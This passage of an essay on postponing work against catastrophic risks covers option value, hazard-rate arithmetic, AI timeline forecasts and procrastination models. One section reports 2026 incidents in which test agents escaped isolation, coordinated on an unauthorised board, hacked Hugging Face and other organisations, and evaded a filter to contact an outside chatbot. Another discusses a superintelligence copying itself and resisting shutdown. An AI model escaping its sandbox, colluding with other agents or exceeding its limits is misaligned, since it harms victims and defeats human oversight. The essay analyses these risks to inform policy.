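The field also grew quickly. *Timeline of AI safety* records the founding of OpenAI and an open letter on AI in 2015, followed in 2016 by the founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This growth fits Ord's view that early work does the most good by setting a direction and attracting people. The evidence that early work caused the growth is weak, though, because AI was advancing rapidly and would have drawn attention to its dangers anyway.

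### Dividing the work between generations

The discussion so far assumes that a single planner decides when to do the work. In practice, starting later often means that different people do it. This suggests a division of labour in which each generation deals with the threats that only it can prevent and leaves later ones to its successors.

Beard and Kaczmarek rely on this idea in a footnote, where they give a small early catastrophe priority over a worse one that later generations have some chance of preventing. They consider it "unlikely to the point of irrelevance" that nobody could prevent the later catastrophe afterwards. They argue that if people today worked on the later one because that was more efficient, they would abandon the victims of the earlier one and let later generations "off the hook".

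This argument's strength depends on how likely later people are to succeed. Suppose an early catastrophe would kill one billion people, a later one would kill eight billion, and people today can prevent only one. Let q be the probability that later people will prevent the later catastrophe without help. Working on the later catastrophe today then saves (1 − q) × 8 billion lives on average, while working on the early one saves one billion. The early one should have priority if q is above 87.5 per cent.

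That condition is demanding, and it becomes far more demanding if the later catastrophe is extinction and future generations count. With the 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's most restrictive estimate, q must be above 99.999 per cent. Beard and Kaczmarek claim only that there is "some chance" that later people will succeed, which isn't enough. Their argument would need support from partiality or fairness, both of which they accept.

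The division of labour is much easier to defend when the earlier threat would also cause extinction. If one asteroid will kill everyone in 2040 and another in 2090, deflecting the second achieves nothing unless somebody deflects the first. If each deflection takes ten years, people today should concentrate on the first asteroid, and those who survive 2040 will have forty years before they must start on the second.

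This arrangement can fail when a threat takes a long time to prevent. If deflecting the second asteroid takes sixty years, work on it must begin by 2030, and only people alive before the first impact date can start it. The generation responsible for a threat is the one alive at the last date when preventive work can safely start, which may not be the generation the threat would kill. Beard and Kaczmarek recognise part of this in another footnote, where they say that present sacrifices are likely to be especially effective when people can see a catastrophe coming.

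Generations can also share the work on a single threat, such as an asteroid. People today could build the telescopes, test a deflection method and train the first engineers, then leave the final mission to people with better spacecraft. This works only if later generations inherit what they need and don't pass the job on again. If one generation leaves all the work to its successors, including the parts that take longest, they will have more to do in less time.

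## Waiting for information when the date is unknown

Few threats have a known date, and some turn out not to exist. This gives people another reason to wait, because they will know more later. Someone can accept this reason while giving deaths in 2090 full weight and expecting no better tools. Economists began to study the value of waiting for information in the 1970s, and their results can favour early precaution as well as delay.

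### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty about the future affects decisions that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. Suppose a dam would be worth 60 to the people of the next period. The valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 90 or 10 to them, and nobody can tell which until that period begins. The valley's average value is 50, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. A planner who waits can keep the valley if it proves to be worth 90 and build the dam if it doesn't, for an average value of 75.

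The extra 15 is the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If D and W are the later values of the dam and the wild valley, and E stands for an average over everything that might happen, the option value is

E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]).

The value of new information can't be negative, because a person who learns new facts is free to ignore them. The planner should still build at once if an extra period with the dam is worth at least 15 more than a period with the valley. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974. Economists call it the irreversibility effect, which means that people who expect to learn more have a reason to avoid steps they can't take back.

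A firm that doesn't know next year's prices has the same reason to wait before sinking money into a factory. Fisher proves the two problems are mathematically identical. In both, waiting has value only if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it.

Neither condition is guaranteed. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whatever society decides. But nobody finds out whether an asteroid is on course for the Earth unless someone pays for telescopes. Other facts emerge only through use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which a company discovers a technology's dangers by using it on a larger scale. This is risky if the company can't reverse the expansion afterwards.

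### Irreversible harm and irreversible costs

Extinction can't be undone, and it kills everyone who might have used the new information. The irreversibility effect therefore favours early precaution against it. But precaution has irreversible parts too. The OECD notes that policy costs can be as irreversible as benefits, for instance when people buy equipment that has only one use. Money spent on an asteroid deflector can't be recovered if the asteroid misses. A restriction on a new technology may outlast the reason for it, and people the technology would have helped may die in the meantime.

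The formula can therefore support either waiting or acting early, depending on how large each mistake would be and how soon people would discover it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies this to climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. The paper cites studies in which, under realistic assumptions, the irreversibility of emissions usually outweighs the value of waiting.

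With a dangerous technology, the step that resembles building the dam may be adopting the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt such a technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator who doesn't know what a firm has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. In their model, the regulator's best guarantee against bad outcomes is to cap how fast the firm can expand and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Wanting to wait and see whether AI is dangerous may therefore be a better argument for deploying it slowly than for starting safety work late.

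#### When expected knowledge favours less caution

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examined when economic theory supports this principle. In their model, people consume a good in two periods, and the amount that builds up may prove toxic in the second. They compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects research results before the second period, and ask whether that society should consume less in the first.

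Better information lets that society adapt, which makes the future look less worrying and encourages it to consume now. But because it will respond to the news, its later exposure will also vary more, and careful people save when the future is more variable. If the risk is small, or the damage can take only two values, the second effect wins when

P > 2A.

Here A is aversion to risk, −v″/v′, where v is the welfare people get from consumption c. P is prudence, −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly they save against uncertainty. With the usual welfare function behind the Ramsey equation, A is η/c and P is (η + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if η is below 1. If η is 1, as in Stern, expected research doesn't affect how much of the suspect good to consume today. If η is 1.25, as in the British review, or 2, as in Nordhaus, expected research is a reason to consume more of it today.

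If people can't clean up the toxic stock, they have another reason for restraint. In a simulation with an η of 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if the damage was irreversible. With an η of 2, better information and irreversibility had opposite effects on first-period consumption.

Gollier and Treich (2012) conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the economic case for precaution on these grounds is weak. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it too finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods, which in the standard model means a high η.

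These results are about pollution that leaves people alive to adjust how much they consume, so we can infer little from them about a threat that might kill everyone before the research is finished.

### A threat that may not be real

Suppose a threat is real with a probability of 10 per cent and would then cost 1,000. Precaution costs 20 and removes 80 per cent of the danger. Doing nothing at all costs 100 on average, while acting now costs

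20 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40.

Waiting reveals whether the threat is real. If it isn't, nobody spends anything. If it is, people pay 20 for precaution and face a remaining expected loss of 200, or 220 in total. But a real threat may strike before anyone finds out. If the chance of that is q, waiting costs

0.1 × [q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 220] = 22 + 78q.

| Chance that a real threat strikes first | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
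|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 40 |
| 15% | 33.7 | 40 |
| 23% | 40 | 40 |
| 30% | 45.4 | 40 |

Waiting saves 18 on average, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the 20 was never needed. It also adds an average loss of 78q, because a real threat may come early. The saving and the added loss are equal when q is 18/78, or about 23 per cent.

The next table keeps q at 15 per cent and changes one other assumption at a time.

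| Assumption changed | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33.7 |
| The threat would cost 10,000 | 220 | 321.7 |
| Precaution taken late removes only 60% of the danger | 40 | 50.7 |
| The investigation misses one real threat in ten | 40 | 40.3 |
| Half the cost of precaution is recoverable after a false alarm | 31 | 33.7 |

Waiting has the lower expected loss in the original case, but any one of these changes reverses that. When the threat would cause a loss of 10,000, the break-even chance of an early strike falls from 23 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Waiting is therefore hard to justify when the threat is extinction, unless the threat is very unlikely, precaution is very expensive or an early strike is almost impossible.

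Learning today whether the threat is real would be worth 18 (40 minus 22), nearly as much as precaution costs. A reason to wait for information can therefore also be a good reason to spend money now on finding it.

### Why an average date is not a deadline

The longer it takes to find out whether a threat is real, the more likely it is to strike first. If a real threat has a 3 per cent chance of striking each year, the cumulative chance passes 23 per cent during the ninth year. In the original example, waiting is worthwhile only if the answer arrives before then.

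At 3 per cent a year, the average time until the threat arrives is 33 years, and it would be easy to conclude that the problem is a generation away. But the chance that it arrives within ten years is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

The event has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 23 years and a 63 per cent chance of arriving before its average date. The average is later than the median because a few very long waits raise it.

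Suppose a defence takes fifteen years to build. If a government starts now, there is a 37 per cent chance that the threat arrives before it finishes. If it starts in year 18, aiming to finish in year 33, the chance rises to 63 per cent. If it waits until the expected date is fifteen years away, it will never start, because with a constant hazard rate the average remaining wait stays at 33 years for as long as the threat has not arrived.

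Small monthly risks add up in the same way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1 per cent monthly hazard, which comes to about 11 per cent over a year. People who stop the dangerous activity after a year can avoid later risk, but they have already taken the 11 per cent risk.

A danger that comes with a single event, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, has no constant hazard rate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's term "step risk" for this kind of danger. The date of the step depends partly on what people decide to build. Years without a disaster are therefore no evidence of safety, because AI companies may be getting closer to the step during those years.

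### Forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. For each forecast, the table gives the date by which the forecaster thinks advanced AI is as likely as not to have arrived.

| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
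| The same institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" system that passes several tests of language, maths and game playing | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general" system that also passes a harder set of tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |

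Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, and Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. The institute's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its experts give such AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, so the overall chance they give it of arriving by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent rather than 50. The institute has also warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

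Most of the revisions have been towards earlier dates. In 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* quoted a Metaculus forecast of 2041 for artificial general intelligence, about nine years later than the site's current date for a general system. Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting that AI will arrive soon, has moved his forecast later. A few years ago, his middle forecast for AI able to do almost all remote jobs was 2027. But in April 2026 he and his colleagues estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, compared with about seven months in the research group METR's measurements for 2019 to 2025.

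#### Planning for a wide range of dates

In his essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that people should stop asking whose date is right, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Many of them also give wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His middle forecast is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred.

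He warns officials against picking whichever date in the range suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider that outcome credible too. Anyone who dismisses AI risk because 2050 is the middle forecast makes the same mistake.

Ord also rejects waiting until the date is clear, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are under way, when only hasty and blunt responses would be left. In the two-period example, people would accept the drawbacks of waiting and learn almost nothing from it. That conclusion is stronger for the date than for the danger itself, since testing existing systems is already a way to learn something about how they can fail.

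Ord advises hedging. Governments, charities and universities should give the early arrival of transformative AI more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. People who already work on AI safety may be neglecting the later dates. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. Training students, founding a research field or building an organisation can be worthwhile for the same reason. He guesses that if someone's best project takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the risk that AI arrives first.

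A later arrival also calls for different plans. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may make better chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore recommends relying less on the details of today's politics and avoiding claims that would discredit people who worry about AI if nothing dramatic happens for a decade. He adds that none of this is a reason to slow down, because nobody knows whether the arrival will be early or late.

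### Later chances to intervene

Some people accept that the date is uncertain but expect several chances to step in before a disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. It holds that before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give it control over the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and that they could step in at each point. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to kill them, and turn it off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk.

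The argument is right that the future of AI depends on human decisions, but a checkpoint helps only if people see a warning, have time to respond and have the power to stop what is happening. If each condition has an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, the checkpoint works only about half the time. Many checkpoints are reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. Five checkpoints that each work half the time would let through about 3 per cent of dangers if they fail independently, but half if they all fail in the same cases, perhaps because nobody notices the danger.

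Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence are weak. A system that far surpasses people at planning and persuasion could earn money, break into computer networks and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. It wouldn't need permission to use a weapons system if it could hack into one. This argument is convincing for an AI that meets the definition of superintelligence, but it doesn't establish how long people would first have to deal with systems that are dangerous but containable.

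They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but see two problems with it. Developers may not recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, since abilities can appear unexpectedly and the tools for inspecting a model can mislead. Companies under competitive pressure may also play down the danger. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

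#### A warning that everyone accepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argued that people shouldn't count on a clear warning that advanced AI is close. Yudkowsky described an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did so when two actors in the room ignored the smoke. In his view, a fire alarm also assures people that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for advanced AI. He added that even inventors can misjudge how close they are, as Wilbur Wright did when he said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother flew.

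Events in 2026 partly tested both views. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

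The warning signs were visible, but not always right away or to the people in charge. The companies still had time to respond. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. This response was better than Yudkowsky's essay would suggest, and better than the response to the 2023 letter. But the episode wasn't a fire alarm in his sense, because industry leaders still disagreed about whether everyone should slow down.

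The first round of measures didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It also shelved the October release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

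The September pause covered more than the one in August. Gan separates the danger of running an existing model from the danger of building a stronger one, and points out that a halt in development removes only the second. OpenAI also restricted tool use in September, which reduced the danger of running an existing model.

In each of these cases, people could still shut the systems down, and each company controlled only its own systems. The incidents are fair evidence that developers will respond to limited harm that outsiders can see. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that hides what it is doing until it is hard to stop, or about a company that sees a warning but expects its rivals to continue.

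## How "there will be more time later" can defeat itself

People who postpone preventive work usually expect somebody to do it in the end. The claim that there will be more time later can undermine that expectation in several ways:

- If the claim is a good reason to wait this year, it may be an equally good reason next year and every year after that, so nobody ever starts.
- The later date exists only for people who have survived the danger until then.
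- The knowledge and institutions that would make later work easier may exist only if somebody starts building them early.
- The people who are supposed to do the work may reason the same way and leave it to their own successors.

### Later or never

If a threat has a known date, people can't claim forever that there will be more time later. If an asteroid is due to hit in 2090 and deflecting it takes fifteen years, anyone who says in 2076 that there is plenty of time is wrong. If the date is unknown, nobody can point to a particular year when the claim becomes false.

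Suppose a catastrophe has a constant hazard rate h and would cause a loss L. A one-off payment c would end the danger for good, and society discounts costs and losses at a yearly rate ρ (rho). If nobody ever pays, the expected loss in present value is

∫ hL · exp(−(ρ + h)t) dt, from 0 to infinity, = hL/(ρ + h).

The exponent contains h because the catastrophe can strike in year t only if it hasn't struck before. Call this amount V. If people plan to pay in year T, provided the catastrophe hasn't come first, the expected total cost is

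V + (c − V) · exp(−(ρ + h)T).

As T grows, the exponential shrinks steadily from 1 towards 0. If c is less than V, delay raises the total, so it is lowest when people pay at once. If c is more than V, each year of delay lowers the total, so never paying gives a lower total than paying at any date.

Waiting one year saves about (ρ + h)c and adds about hL to the expected loss. Waiting is therefore worthwhile exactly when hL/(ρ + h) is less than c, which is also when never paying is better than paying now.

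With h at 1 per cent, ρ at 3 per cent and L at 1,000, the threshold V is 10/0.04, or 250.

| When people plan to pay | Expected cost if c is 100 | Expected cost if c is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 300 |
| Year 10 | 149 | 284 |
| Year 30 | 205 | 265 |
| Year 50 | 230 | 257 |
| Never | 250 | 250 |

Someone who faces a price of 300 is right to refuse today, but she will have the same reason to refuse in year 10 and in year 50, so she should say "never" rather than "not yet". If she faces a price of 100 and agrees that the work will be worth doing in ten years, she should do it now. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a lecture on the economics of self-control, makes the general point that if doing something next month is beneficial, a person with consistent preferences will find it even more beneficial today, other things being equal, and so would never say "next month, I'll quit smoking".

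Suppose the $20 billion asteroid defence would end the danger for good. If the lives at stake are again worth $32 trillion and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the defence is worth building only if the chance of an impact that kills everyone is above about one in 53,000 a year. Matheny's estimate is one in a million per century. On these figures the defence is not worth building now, and unless something changes, it will not be worth building in 2060 either. Giving weight to future generations would greatly increase the value of the lives at stake and could justify the defence, but it would then justify building it now rather than later.

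Waiting can be the right choice only if people can name a change they expect. If the price of 300 will fall by 5 per cent a year, it is best to wait about twenty years, until it has dropped to 111, at an expected total cost of 187. Waiting can also make sense if the danger is growing. At a constant price of 300, people should pay once the hazard rate passes about 1.29 per cent, which takes about 29 years if the rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. New information can be another reason to wait.

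### The futures that nobody reports

At a price of 300, waiting one year saves 9 in interest. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the catastrophe strikes during that year, in which case people lose 1,000 but nobody survives to pay the 300. The net expected loss is 7, so waiting is better by 2. If the calculation didn't subtract the unpaid 300, the expected loss would be 10 and waiting would be worse by 1.

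The people who reach the later date will have a misleading view of the policy of waiting. If a hundred worlds each face a 1 per cent yearly hazard and wait thirty years, the catastrophe strikes in about 26 of them. In the other 74, people can truthfully say that they waited thirty years and nothing happened. Unless they were unsure of the hazard rate to begin with, they learn nothing new from this, and the next thirty years are as dangerous as the last.

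### Progress that depends on an early start

In the example with a falling price, somebody has to make the price fall. Suppose this takes research costing 2 a year for twenty years, worth about 27 today. The total cost of waiting then rises from 187 to about 215, still less than the cost of paying 300 now or never paying. But if nobody funds the research, the price in year 20 is still 300, and the plan to pay it then has an expected cost of about 272, more than that of never paying. Anyone who wants to wait because prevention will get cheaper therefore has a reason to start funding the research now.

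Some progress against distant risks happens without deliberate effort. Companies will probably build better rockets to launch satellites, whether or not anyone worries about asteroids. But nobody has the same commercial reason to map the orbits of dangerous asteroids or negotiate a treaty on who may deflect one.

Delay can also make the problem itself harder. Gardiner (2006) points out in *A Perfect Moral Storm* that a generation that fails to act on climate change adds to the problem it passes on. More greenhouse gas accumulates, and people build more power stations and factories that run on fossil fuels, so switching away from fossil fuels later costs more than switching early. He cites a calculation that if emissions keep growing by 2 per cent a year, they will be 22 per cent higher in ten years and 35 per cent higher in fifteen. Waiting doesn't make an asteroid heavier, but a dangerous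 technology may resemble climate change more closely, because businesses come to depend on it and will resist later limits.

### Putting off a task every day

So far, the decision-maker has been assumed to have consistent preferences, but many people don't. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the immediate present, can make people postpone work that they think they should do.

Suppose a task costs $100 today and $5 more for each day it waits. The person who has to do it gives today's costs full weight and all later costs 90 per cent weight. Doing the task tomorrow would cost $105, which feels like $94.50 today, so she puts it off. Tomorrow she compares $105 with $110, which will then feel like $99, and puts it off again. After thirty days the task costs $250. A week before the task came up, she would have chosen to do it on the first day, because every possible date was still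 in the future and she gave all the costs the same 90 per cent weight.

A high but consistent discount rate is a poor explanation for this behaviour. The rate would have to be nearly 5 per cent a day to justify a day's delay, and at that rate a benefit a year away would keep about one fifty-millionth of its weight.

In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), the economist George Akerlof argued that small, repeated errors of this kind can add up to a large loss. He applied the idea to savings, crime, drug abuse, politics and bureaucratic organisations. Some economists reply that the standard model of rational choice can explain his main examples just as well.

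The harm from present bias depends largely on whether people foresee their own behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, compare "naive" people, who expect to behave consistently from tomorrow on, with "sophisticated" people, who know they won't. They find that when a task has an immediate cost, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people. The person in the example would accept a two-day delay, because 110 feels like 99, but not a three-day delay, because 115 feels like 103.5. If she foresees that she would otherwise wait three days or more, she does the task today.

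Most people probably fall somewhere in between. *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), by the same two economists, studies people who know they have a problem but underestimate it. It shows that even slight naivety can lead to severe procrastination in some situations. It also finds that people may put off important goals for longer than trivial ones, because whether someone ever does a task depends on the effort it takes now and the benefits lost by a brief delay, and hardly at all on its total value.

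Suppose an official with the same 90 per cent weight on the future can set up only one of two programmes to detect new diseases. The small one costs 10 and brings benefits of 2 a day, starting the day after she sets it up. The large one costs 100 and brings 10 a day. The large programme is worth far more over a year, so she plans to set it up. But waiting a day makes its cost feel 10 lower, while the lost benefits feel like only 9, so she postpones it every day. She therefore sets up neither programme, though she would have set up the small one at once if it had been her only option. Delaying it by a day would have made its cost feel 1 lower, but the lost benefits would have felt like 1.8.

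Work against existential risk is especially prone to this kind of delay. Extinction would be an enormous loss, but delaying the work by another day rarely changes the danger by much.

#### What experiments have found

The economist Richard Thaler found that people valued $15 immediately about as much as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. Their answers imply yearly discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. The psychologist George Ainslie found that many people preferred $50 immediately to $100 in six months, but not $50 in three months to $100 in nine, even though the payments were six months apart in both choices.

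These answers fit present bias but don't prove it. A person may take the smaller sum because she isn't sure the experimenter will pay the larger one later. If she doesn't know how unreliable he is, her discount rate should fall as the payments get further away, just as it does when a hazard rate is uncertain. If she plans to wait for the $100 and the offer still stands after three months, she has more reason to trust him and can keep to her plan. To show that people abandon their plans, researchers have to ask them again when the earlier payment is due, or watch what they do.

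In *Procrastination and Impatience*, Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2007) compared people's choices between sooner and later rewards with their actual behaviour, and found that those who preferred the sooner rewards were also more likely to procrastinate. They paid both kinds of reward by cheque, so that neither was more trouble to collect. A later version of the paper measured procrastination partly through a game that students could join late. In each of the first three weeks, one student who had already joined won a prize, so joining late clearly reduced a student's chance of winning. The study uses "procrastination" for both planned and unplanned delay, so the link doesn't show how many of the late students had expected to join sooner.

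*The Paradox of Doom*, which mainly argues that a belief in extinction makes people more impatient, cites Imai and colleagues (2021) to support the view that people discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future. There is fairly good evidence that many individuals are biased towards the present, but much of it comes from students choosing between small sums, so it doesn't measure how strongly a government would tend to postpone work on a threat decades away.

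### Leaving the work to the next generation

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the usual formula for present bias in 1968 to describe a society in which each generation gives its own welfare extra weight over that of everyone who comes later. Such a society can postpone a task in the same way as the person in the example. But she eventually suffers the consequences of her own delay, whereas a generation may be dead before they arrive.

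Gardiner compares this situation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if all refuse, but each does better by refusing, whatever the others do. Countries that pollute a shared atmosphere are often in that position. They can escape it by agreeing on penalties, because they exist at the same time and also deal with one another on trade and security.

In what Gardiner calls the Pure Intergenerational Problem, generations don't overlap. Almost every generation would prefer that all of them limit their pollution, but each prefers to pollute once it has the power to decide. The first generation gains nothing from the restraint of later ones, so it has no selfish reason to cooperate. If it refuses, the second generation inherits the harm and has no selfish reason to cooperate either. Later generations can't punish earlier ones or offer them anything in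 return. Other writers call this passing the buck between generations.

Gardiner adds that delay can force terrible choices on later people. If an early generation lets the climate cross a dangerous threshold, a later one may be able to protect itself only by emitting even more, which would harm its own successors.

He also warns of moral corruption, by which he means that people may pick out the considerations that excuse them, such as scientific uncertainty or calculations with high discount rates. A convenient argument for waiting may still be correct, but its convenience is a reason to ask whether the person making it would accept it if she had to bear the consequences of delay herself.

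Gardiner's analysis fits a threat centuries away better than one fifty years away. Real generations overlap, and many of today's decision-makers, or their children, would be among the victims of an extinction in 2076. Gardiner thinks overlap complicates the problem without solving it. For a threat within a lifetime, though, overlap gives even selfish people some reason to act, and it lets younger voters put pressure on older ones.

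In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner proposes a remedy: a global constitutional convention focused on future generations. A permanent institution could represent later people's interests in a way that elections don't. But people alive today would have to set it up and give it real power, and his analysis implies that they have little selfish reason to do so.

A shared deadline helps, but it may not make people start early. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith's *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* studies games in which several agents must together perform a costly action a certain number of times before time runs out. Each agent wants the task completed but would rather contribute less. The paper finds that a rational agent who can't see what the others will do tends to put off its share. If a task needs four actions in ten rounds, people who start in the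 seventh round can still finish, but only if nothing goes wrong. When nobody knows the date of a threat, people can't tell when they have reached their last chance to start.

### The button that nobody presses

Trusting one's successors to act can lead to endless delay, even when acting has no downside and nobody is selfish. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of advanced AI, call this the procrastination paradox.

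Imagine an endless line of agents, one for each moment in time, who all want a button pressed. It makes no difference who presses it or when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will press it. The first agent then reasons as follows.

1. The next agent follows the same rule.
2. So the next agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will press it.
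3. Whatever the next agent can prove is true.
4. Therefore somebody will press the button later, and the first agent can leave it alone.

The second agent reasons the same way, and so does every agent after it. They are all sure that someone will press the button, so nobody presses it.

The mistake is repeating the third step forever. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. It concerns endless chains of mathematical theories that contain ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can be true only of systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. Such a theory can prove that somebody presses the button at some moment, even though nobody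 presses it at any moment numbered by an ordinary whole number.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats the paradox as part of the wider problem of how an agent can trust a successor, including a more intelligent version of itself. It is also a problem if the agent trusts its successor too little. By Löb's theorem, if a system could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system can prove it, then it could prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent system therefore can't fully verify its own reasoning or that of a successor that reasons in the same way.

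A weaker kind of trust avoids the paradox. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) constructs an endless chain of sound theories, each proving only that the next never contradicts itself. This is enough to trust the next theory's proof that something will never happen, because if it did happen, a simple check would reveal a contradiction. Proofs that somebody will act one day need stronger trust, since no single day can show that such a claim is false. Demski's later *Understanding Trust* studies which properties survive when agents that maximise expected utility change themselves or build successors.

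Some readers doubt that the paradox matters in practice, because no real line of successors is endless. The last member of a finite line knows that nobody comes after her, so she presses the button. The paradox also disappears if a late press is worth less than an early one, or if pressing requires no sacrifice and there is any chance that later agents will fail. An agent who must sacrifice the equivalent of 1 per cent of the benefit should still press if she thinks the chance that all her successors fail is well above 1 per cent.

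The paradox is therefore only an analogy for human institutions, but the faulty inference is familiar. Each official in a chain may be confident that the work will get done because the next official is competent, though nobody in the chain has agreed to do it. In *Rational procrastination*, the philosopher Schwarz describes a Professor Procrastinate who keeps playing a computer game instead of making an overdue phone call. The professor values present pleasure more than future pleasure, so at each moment he prefers to play now and call later. But putting off the call gives him a reason to doubt that he will make it later. If he is honest about this, he has to compare calling now with perhaps never calling.

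### The saver who never spends

Perfect patience can fail in the same way as present bias. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine someone who doesn't care when she enjoys her resources and whose investments always grow. She saves as much as she can and keeps putting off spending, so she becomes "fabulously rich while living in abject poverty".

At 3 per cent interest, £100 grows to about £1,900 in a century. A saver who wants only to spend the largest possible sum can always do better by waiting longer, so no date is best, but never spending the money is the worst choice of all. If she also risks losing everything, the expected sum still grows for ever when that risk is below about 3 per cent a year, but above that she should spend the money now.

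Ramsey's theory of saving avoids this without discounting welfare, because in it each extra pound does less for a richer person. His rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the benefit of spending one more pound, should equal the gap between present welfare and the highest possible welfare. If a person's yearly welfare is 1 − £1,000/c, where c is her spending, the gap is £1,000/c and the benefit of an extra pound is £1,000/c², so she should save as much as she spends. On an income of £40,000 she spends £20,000 every year, so she never starves for the sake of the future.

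A charity that invests its money to fight a greater danger later can end up never spending it. It may be right to expect that a larger fund will do more good, but the same reasoning will apply whenever it considers spending. It needs a rule for when to spend, based on how fast the value of an extra pound falls or on how near the danger is.

### When postponement is sound

A plan to start later can avoid these failures if it includes a fixed trigger, preserves people's ability to act, and explains why starting later is better.

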